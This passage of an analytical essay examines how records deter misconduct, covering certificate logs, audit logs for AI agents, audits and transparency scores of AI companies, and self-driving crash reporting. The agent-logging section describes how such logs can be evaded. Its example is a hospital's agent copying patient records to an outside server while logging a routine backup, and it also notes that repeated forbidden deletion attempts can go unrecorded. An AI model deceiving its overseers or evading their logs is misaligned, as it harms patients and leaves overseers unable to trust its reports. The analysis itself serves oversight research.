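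The certificate logs helped Google carry out its penalty against Entrust. Chrome uses the logs' timestamps to decide whether an Entrust certificate is too new to accept, so Entrust could not evade the November 2024 deadline by backdating certificates. Older certificates kept working until they expired, which gave websites time to find another supplier. A browser maker's threat of exclusion is more credible if carrying it out will not suddenly cut people off from thousands of websites.

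### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service, but only to devices that trusted Fina and whose traffic they could intercept. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

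All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs logs itself and alerts its customers to unexpected certificates, but its alerts did not cover numerical addresses. It had also not switched on alerts for all of its own names, because it had so many that staff could not keep up with the alerts. The first public warning appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two direct reports before a third led them to investigate on 3 September. Fina revoked the last three certificates the next morning.

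Fina had revoked the other nine earlier, five within about half an hour of issue, but it had kept issuing more. Publication had no visible effect on Fina's conduct while nobody was reading the entries. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that connect to services like 1.1.1.1 do not require certificates to be logged. Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked in those programs on devices that trusted Fina.

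### Detection and exclusion

Browser makers excluded DigiNotar from the market before public certificate logs existed, so their power to punish a certificate authority does not come from the logs. This power is unusually strong because few websites will buy a certificate that browsers reject. In the deterrence formula, the logs raise the chances of detection and attribution, while exclusion provides the sanction and the loss.

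In the 1.1.1.1 case, nobody was checking the log, and Fina, which issued the false certificates, faced only a weak threat of losing trust. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default, so their makers had no trust to withdraw. Microsoft did trust it, and moved to block the certificates within hours of Cloudflare's warning.

These cases do not show how much misconduct the combination deters, because an authority that tightened its checks for fear of Symantec's fate would not have caused a scandal. Comparing the number of false certificates before and after logging became compulsory would not help, since nobody could count them reliably without logs.

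### Merkle logs for AI agents

Several designs published in 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that keeps a Merkle log of agents' actions on a person's own computer. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. When Zhang bypassed the program and altered a stored entry, the proof for that entry failed.

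PunkGo proves that particular entries are in the log and unchanged. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) does the same for the record of a whole run, sealing it with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. An investigator can also replay a run using the model's stored responses, although only two of ten test runs that used tools completed when replayed. NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but no independent party has yet tried its procedure for outside verification.

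A seal cannot protect a record that is lost before it is saved. Many systems allow an action and write the log entry a moment later, so a crash in between destroys the evidence. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that gives a signed receipt for each decision to allow or refuse a request. The receipt shows whether the record had reached permanent storage. Waiting for storage raises the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cuts capacity from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry, much as an auditor can with a certificate log's timestamp.

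*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) is mainly about working out which agent caused an accident. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages that it acted on. After an accident, the software changes or removes a message and reruns the events to test whether the harm would still have happened. Deleting a message that others refer to leaves a visible gap, which creates uncertainty about the agent that wrote it but cannot clear that agent. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the software identified no culprit, while language models acting as judges always named one.

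### False and missing entries

A certificate log stores the certificate itself, but an agent's log stores a description of an action that happened outside the log. Suppose the hospital's agent copies patient records to an outside server and reports a routine backup to PunkGo. PunkGo checks the report's format but not its truth, then adds it to the log, and every later proof succeeds.

The company can also create a false record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false account of a run that no later check will detect. Beshane's receipts likewise do not prove that any AI model ran. Someone with full control of the computer running PunkGo, such as a developer using its own machines, could stop the program, change its entries and rebuild the tree.

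Omissions are just as hard to rule out. NovaFabric recorded all the expected calls to AI models and to tools that use a common connection standard, but it captured only about 65 per cent of the types of evidence that its ten test scenarios called for. It never makes an agent wait for the recorder, so it may drop events when its local storage is full. Beshane's prototype stops working if it cannot write a record. The hospital might prefer NovaFabric's approach because the hospital's agent would keep running during a fault. Beshane's is better for deterrence because a company cannot avoid being recorded by overloading the recorder.

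PunkGo deliberately does not record actions that it refuses. In one test it recorded 15 permitted actions but not the five forbidden ones. An agent could therefore try repeatedly to delete a protected table without the attempts appearing in the log, although Zhang says that users could choose to record refusals. Audita covers only messages that pass through its recorded channel, so it misses instructions that reach an agent by another route.

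Even a complete record would not settle every question of blame. Du and Chen prove that no test that uses only the record can both clear every agent that followed its rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. An agent can follow all its rules and still make an honest mistake.

An outside service could refuse unlogged requests, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The hospital's database, for example, could reject any deletion that arrived without a receipt from a log the developer did not control. In Notarized Agents, a related proposal by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the service that receives an agent's request signs a record of what it observed. The hospital would then not have to rely on the agent's or the developer's account of the deletion. Neither approach would record a manager's decision to skip a safety test, because that decision does not pass through an outside service.

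## Published audits and scores of AI companies

People who publish audits and scores of AI companies usually depend on customers, investors and journalists to react, because they can't shut a company out of the market as browser makers can with a careless certificate authority. Their work shows how far publicity alone can change what developers build.

### Three face-analysis products

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed whether a photographed face was a man's or a woman's, and other firms could build this software into their own products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

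Two existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80 and 86 per cent), so a product could score well overall and still fail often on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin types, and the researchers calculated separate error rates for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men. The worst product misclassified the gender of 34.7 per cent of darker women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter men.

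The researchers used the same access as any paying customer, so the companies could not choose their auditors or withhold anything from them. Each company received the paper in December 2017, with the other companies' names removed, and knew it would be published. Newspapers reported the results in February 2018.

### The retest in August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products on the same faces and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified in May 2017 and August 2018.

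| Product | Darker women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 → 1.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 6.2 → 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 9.9 → 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 → 17.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 4.4 |
| Amazon | no test → 31.4 | no test → 0.0 | no test → 8.7 |
| Kairos | no test → 22.5 | no test → 0.0 | no test → 6.6 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and the largest improvement was for darker-skinned women, for whom the audit had found the highest error rates. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. In 2018, the error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were closer to the named companies' rates from a year earlier than to Microsoft's new ones. This suggests that the industry as a whole had not been improving at the same pace.

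This is reasonable evidence that the audit changed the products, but the comparison is much weaker because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, and those named in the first audit were not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the audit. Some of the improvement may also have been planned already. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, compared with about 190 days for the other two companies in the first audit.

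The companies may also have tuned their products to the test. They did not have the researchers' photo set, but the paper described how to rebuild it from public websites. A product trained on similar portraits could do well in the retest and still fail on snapshots in poor light. A test on new faces would have helped to show whether the companies had done this.

Having outsiders do the retest mattered because IBM got a much lower error rate when it ran its own version of the audit. IBM reported 3.5 per cent for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0 per cent. IBM had counted only the guesses its software made with at least 99 per cent confidence.

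A better result on one task did not make face analysis fair in general. In 2019 the American standards agency, NIST, tested 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the program. IBM's attempt to fix the original problem also created a privacy problem. To make its training data more varied, it collected faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people pictured. The audit measured accuracy, so it could not detect this loss of privacy, much as a truck's electronic logbook records hours but not speeding.

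The companies named in the audit fixed a fault it had publicised, but that fault may not have been misconduct. Amazon and Kairos are a better test of deterrence, because they had six months after the news coverage to check their own products before anyone named them. Kairos responded publicly to the audit, but both companies' products were still much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

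### What the vendors did later

In June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon banned police from using its product for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until Congress regulated it. In 2022, Microsoft said it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender.

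The audit probably contributed to these decisions. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters about face recognition. But the companies acted more than two years after the audit and within days of huge demonstrations, so the protests are more likely to have prompted them. By then, many campaigners were asking for limits on police use, a demand that more accurate software would not have met.

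### Scoring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on what they disclose. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses. The index's 100 indicators, each worth a point, cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. For example, a company can earn one point for disclosing how much computing power the final training run took and another for disclosing incidents of misuse.

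Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, present the third edition:

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

A company can get a high score without behaving well, because a developer that publishes an alarming safety test can earn the same point as one whose model passed. The researchers score the information they can gather and do not check it against a company's internal records.

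### Why the scores rose and then fell

For the first edition, the researchers used information that was already public. For the second, in 2024, they asked companies to submit reports and then discussed the answers with them. Companies in the 2024 edition released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The eight developers that appeared in both editions all published something new, and their scores rose by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one.

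Much of the rise in scores therefore came from companies answering a questionnaire. Several gained points by stating that they used no human labour to create training data, which required no change in how they worked. The answers are still useful because they gave the public new information, but they are weak evidence that any company changed how it trained, tested or released its models.

The 2025 drop in scores is harder to interpret because the index changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter so that vague answers would no longer count. They also added companies, including the two that came last. Fewer firms cooperated, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the thirteen.

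The addition of new companies cannot explain why Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Harder questions could explain it, since a company that disclosed the same information as the year before might now score lower. But at least some information did disappear. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Scoring both years' disclosures against the same indicators would show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

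The ranking also gives some evidence of how far reputation motivates companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker discloses details such as electricity use, but business customers may ask for this kind of information before they buy.

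### Public lists of AI incidents

Incident databases record harm after it has happened. The best known, the AI Incident Database, follows aviation's example and is meant to keep product teams from repeating past failures. Its editors compile entries largely from news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a mostly automated tracker that was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The non-profit MITRE lets companies confidentially share reports of attacks on their systems, much as pilots report safety incidents to NASA.

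The yearly totals are a poor measure of how companies behave. More entries may mean more harm, more AI in use or more journalists looking for stories. Editors also add old events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 entries added between February and April 2026, some of them for earlier events.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that both developers and users of AI report too little. Even public accounts of incidents may lack the detail needed to learn from them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security firm Manifold examined 59 public cases of AI agents doing harm their operators had not intended. The public accounts fully explained the root cause in only 24 per cent of cases, and gave the agents' exact model and version in 12 per cent. Without the version,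 outsiders cannot tell whether the product they are using has the same fault.

### From news reports to securities filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether incidents in the AI Incident Database also appeared in the reports that American listed companies file with the SEC. They began with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026. They excluded 243 that involved private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and many more in which they could not confidently identify a company. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

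For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event reports from the following twelve months. They looked for the incident itself, the technology and the type of harm, then recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
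| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language matched either the technology or the harm, but not both. For example, a company whose chatbot had given someone dangerous advice might have warned investors only that chatbots could infringe copyright.

The seven incidents in the first two rows involved Zillow, General Motors, Meta and Tesla, and most came with large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring cost at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. None of the 57 incidents that involved errors by generative AI, such as chatbots, led to a specific disclosure.

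The result is fairly robust. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found no disclosure that their search had missed. The second row is less reliable because another coder classified all three of its incidents differently, but that disagreement could reduce the total only from seven to five.

The low figure does not show that companies broke the law. They have to tell investors what is material, and many of these incidents were probably too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. No general American rule required them to report AI incidents during the period. Investors could have read about the incidents in the press, but they lacked the company's own account in a document that exposes it to penalties if the account is false.

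A specific duty to report can produce such an account. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In May 2026 CB Financial Services reported under this rule that its subsidiary, Community Bank, had exposed customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers through an unauthorised AI application, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows*. The company did not expect a material effect on its finances, but judged the incident material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data. This is only one case, but the company told investors about it without first suffering a loss on the scale of Zillow's.

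### Missing events and missing responses

A list built from news reports leaves out failures that never make the news. If the hospital from the earlier example settled quietly with the company whose agent deleted its appointments, journalists might never hear of it and the database would have no entry. Harm is also easy to miss when victims do not know that software was involved, as when an algorithm rejects a job application. The list may also include a famous company's minor mistake and omit an obscure supplier's serious one.

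The list can also miss how companies responded. Suppose a newspaper does report the deletion, and the supplier then restores the approval step, warns its other customers and dismisses the manager who removed the step. The newspaper may not write a second story, and the entry would then record only the deletion. Chincholikar and Chawla examined only three types of filing, so their search would also miss a response that the supplier announced on its website or in a call with investors. Companies may therefore have made many more repairs than the seven disclosures counted, or they may have done nothing about most of the other 300 incidents.

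### How much companies fear for their reputation

Companies increasingly warn investors that AI could harm their business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 annual filings, found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, though the mentions were often generic. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (Lee, 2025) found that 38 per cent of S&P 500 companies cite damage to their reputation, more than cite any other AI risk. Lee cautions that lawyers write these passages defensively and take account of what other companies have written.

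Fear of reputational damage seems to be a limited deterrent to misconduct, because the reputational worry companies mention most often is that an AI project will fail to deliver what they promised. That worry gives a company a reason to make its product work, but it may also give it a reason to hide the product's failures.

Reputation deters a breach only if enough customers would leave. Suppose the hospital's supplier has 400 customers who each bring in $100,000 of profit a year, and it saves $2 million a year by removing the approval step. The threat of a published audit would make removing the step unprofitable only if the supplier expected to lose more than twenty customers. Hospitals that have spent months connecting the agent to their records may stay despite a bad audit, particularly if nobody has tested the rival products. Buolamwini and Gebru made switching easier to consider by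 testing competing products on the same faces, so a customer unhappy with IBM's results could see that Microsoft's were better.

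## Crash records of self-driving and driver-assistance cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, ordered companies that put automated driving systems on American roads to report their crashes. Unlike a transparency questionnaire, which AI companies can ignore, the order is binding. No other AI systems have such a long compulsory record of failures.

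### What a car stores and who can read it

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking, accelerator and seat-belt data around a crash. A 2015 federal law makes this data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs their consent or a court order to read it. The recorder does not have to store camera footage or whether software was steering.

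An automated car's logs can include video, the objects the software recognised and the path it planned. A robotaxi company often owns its cars, so it holds all their logs. After a serious crash, a privately owned Tesla can send its data to the manufacturer in a form that the owner cannot easily read. Government investigators normally read an aircraft's recorders themselves after a major accident, whereas car regulators usually start from the company's report and have to ask for the data behind it.

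### What the reporting order requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. It separates driver assistance, in which software steers and brakes while a human watches the road, from automated driving, in which software does all the driving in at least some conditions. The deadlines depend on the harm:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
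|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
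| No collision | No report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting it on the grounds that the software handed control back to the driver one second before the collision. The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears through a news story or lawsuit whose facts nobody has confirmed. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

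NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The written account is often the most useful of the three to an outsider.

The order became less demanding in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update those reports. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because its staff often took several days to follow up. It also stopped requiring companies with nothing to report to confirm this every month. This saves paperwork, but a company that fails to report its crashes no longer has to falsely confirm that it had none, and a missing report can now mean either that nothing happened or that nobody filed it.

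NHTSA expects the 106 companies covered to send about 9,100 new crash reports a year. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, the agency declined to add near misses, miles driven or independent verification, and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The ideas it rejected included "cryptographic audit ledgers". It argued that verification would add to companies' work and delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. This is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but NHTSA could still check some later. It could compare 100 randomly chosen reports a year with the original video without delaying any of them.

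The agency looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints. These checks can reveal a crash that a company did not report, but they are less likely to reveal what a company left out of its account of a known crash.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

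Cruise had the full video by the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met regulators that day. At the meetings, staff tried to play the video over a poor internet connection but did not mention the dragging. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) then set one-day and ten-day deadlines for crash reports, and Cruise filed both reports without mentioning the dragging.

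California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs.

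The fines were much smaller and came later. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a federal criminal case, about $2.1 million in total. The criminal charge was falsifying a record to influence a federal investigation, an offence that Congress created after the Enron scandal. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

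Cruise had complete video but filed incomplete reports, and only the company could easily compare the two. All the changes came after another agency had told the Department of Motor Vehicles what the reports omitted. The staff knew that a regulator could ask for the video, so the prospect of discovery should have deterred the omission. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, hostility towards regulators and a preoccupation with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision, and people in that state of mind may not consider the risk of exposure at all.

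Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. In the criminal case, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation.

### The data Tesla could not find

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

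Within minutes of the crash, the Tesla sent a snapshot of its data to the company's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Police and the victims' lawyers later asked for the Autopilot data, but Tesla said it could not find the data. The lawyers eventually obtained a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer and hired a hacker known as greentheonly to examine it. He recovered the data and found signs that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla then located the snapshot on its own servers. The plaintiffs' experts said the data showed that the software had detected the parked vehicle and a person beside it. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose.

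In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. After the verdict, Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

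Nobody can tell how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict, because jurors also heard that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Without the hacker's work, though, they would not have seen the software's own record of the crash. The car had made that record automatically, but the victims spent years getting it because Tesla held the only readable copy.

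The verdict does not appear to have changed how Tesla keeps or shares crash data. The company had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers, after a long NHTSA investigation. The month after the verdict, it confidentially settled at least two other lawsuits over fatal crashes in 2019. Fear of a jury can lead a company to pay victims sooner, but a confidential settlement keeps the evidence from the public.

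### How courts open a company's logs

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other and ask to inspect its devices. If a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. If a company loses electronic records that it should have kept for the lawsuit, and nobody can recover or replace them, federal rules let the judge take steps to repair the harm to the other side. If the company destroyed them to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it. Unlike a hash chain, these rules provide a penalty for a missing log.

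Judges have used the same powers over chatbot records. In a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with users' identities removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Users who had deleted their conversations to protect their privacy had no control over these orders.

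Access to crash records through the courts is thorough but slow. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. Few people can use this route, because it requires a harm large enough to justify hiring lawyers and experts. Judges also often let companies keep sensitive records secret from everyone outside the case.

### School buses in Austin

In Austin, Texas, the most important evidence against a self-driving company came from cameras it did not control. Neither the decision on Cruise's permit nor the verdict in the Tesla case depended on a record made by outsiders.

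Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. All 519 of the Austin school district's buses have carried an outside contractor's cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) reports that the cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, between 19 August and 14 November 2025. The district mails each ticket to the car's registered owner, so the violations were easy to attribute to Waymo.

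Bus drivers in Austin had not reported Waymo cars passing their buses, and the school district reviewed its footage only after a similar incident in Atlanta became news, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). The Atlanta incident also led to the first federal investigation, which opened on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason for opening it. The crash-reporting order could not have alerted the agency, because the cars had not hit anything. In January 2026, by contrast, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA began an investigation after Waymo reported the collision under the order.

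Waymo had its own record of the school-bus problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its cars were designed not to block buses. A software release in August changed how they predicted other vehicles' movements. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. The company decided on 30 October to release a correction and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

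This sequence leaves the cause of the repair uncertain. Waymo detected the problem before the federal investigation began, but decided to release the correction after it was under way. The monitoring would probably have led to a repair anyway, though perhaps a slower one. The recall of 3,067 vehicles, filed on 10 December, came after the problem was exposed. It required no further work because all the cars already had the new software.

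### More passes after the software fix

The correction did not end the violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district sent Waymo a letter saying its cars had passed stopped buses five more times after the company gave an assurance on 5 November that the problem was fixed. Those cases are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. But the district recorded another pass on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). It had counted 23 passes by late January (Education Week, 2026) and had issued 25 tickets by early March (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

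At least one of the later passes had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Investigators could explain the mistake because they had the exchange with the assistant as well as the bus's video, which alone might have led them to blame the software.

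On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to stop operating for four hours each morning and four each afternoon, when school buses were busiest. Waymo refused because it disagreed about the risk. Four days later Topka, an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it had paused its service and had a suitable fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The city could not order a pause because in 2017 Texas had barred cities from regulating self-driving cars.

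The original fault was an accident, but Waymo chose to keep running the service at school times when it knew of the violations. Whether that was reckless depends on how dangerous it was. The company said that no collisions had resulted and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The district thought a car would eventually hit a child.

The tickets were too small to influence that choice. Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) puts them at $300 each, or about $7,500 for all 25. Waymo provided hundreds of thousands of rides a week across five cities, so it could lose more than the total fines by suspending its Austin service for one school day. The district's police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A $300 fine may deter a person who pays it from wages, but a company can treat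 it as a minor expense.

A federal finding that the recall had failed would be more serious. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked, because most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. Only about six of Austin's 25 tickets came after that date, so the agency must have learned of many incidents from other sources. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

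### Did other companies become more candid?

Cruise's collapse gave every other robotaxi company a reason to report fully, because they had seen a regulator take away its permit over an omission. NHTSA says that most companies now contact it directly, outside the order, as soon as they learn of a particularly notable crash. This is consistent with deterrence, but the agency gives no figures and doesn't say when companies began doing this. It also made the claim to defend its decision to abolish the one-day deadline.

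Tesla is a counterexample. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why the company had reported many crashes months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. When its robotaxis began to have reportable crashes that year, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the written accounts of them, while Waymo let the agency publish the accounts of Waymo's crashes. The companies' different businesses may explain some of this. California regulators could suspend Waymo's permits, as they had suspended Cruise's, but Tesla mostly sold driver-assistance cars to private owners and did not need such a permit for them.

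Companies also have fewer ways to show that they are open about safety. NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme in June 2026 under which self-driving companies would have shared more safety information, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A fair test would compare companies' reports with an independent record of the same crashes, before and after Cruise lost its permit. Nobody has published such a comparison. Counting reports would not be a fair test, because the companies have put more cars on the road and NHTSA has changed which crashes they must report.

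### Crash counts without miles

Companies object that publishing crash counts alone is misleading. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles, and another reports 10 in one million. The first has four times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate, at two per million miles compared with ten. A newspaper that ranked them by the number of crashes reported would make the safer company look worse.

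Adjusting for miles driven would not make companies' crash counts fully comparable. A robotaxi in a city centre meets more pedestrians than a car on a motorway, and companies differ in how many of their crashes they discover. A manufacturer whose cars send back data automatically will report kinds of crashes that a rival without such data would miss among its own cars. If the public treats the larger number as evidence of worse driving, the rival has a reason not to install better recording. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies have sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as self-driving systems, and vice versa.

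Crash counts for the same city can differ widely between sources. The Texas Tribune reports that Austin recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while the newspaper counted just under two dozen in NHTSA's data. Austin recorded the collisions it heard about, while NHTSA's data came from reports that companies were required to file.

NHTSA says that it collects the reports to find defects, not to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. A count is often enough for that purpose. It was clear without mileage data, for example, that Waymo's cars should not pass a bus while children were boarding. But the public also uses the reports to judge whether self-driving cars are safe, and it currently has to rely largely on mileage that companies choose to publish. Waymo's claim of a fivefold reduction in injury crashes would be more convincing if the company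 had to report its miles under the same threat of penalties as its crashes.

Rates also matter for judging whether a repair worked. Austin's cameras caught about three illegal passes every two weeks before mid-November 2025 and about one every three weeks from then until early March, including the school holidays. That looks like a large improvement, yet NHTSA found that most incidents came after the repair. Both findings could be true if Waymo's cars were meeting many more school buses in other cities, or if NHTSA's investigators searched the later months more thoroughly. To decide between these explanations, the agency needs to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered in each period, and probably only Waymo has a record of that.

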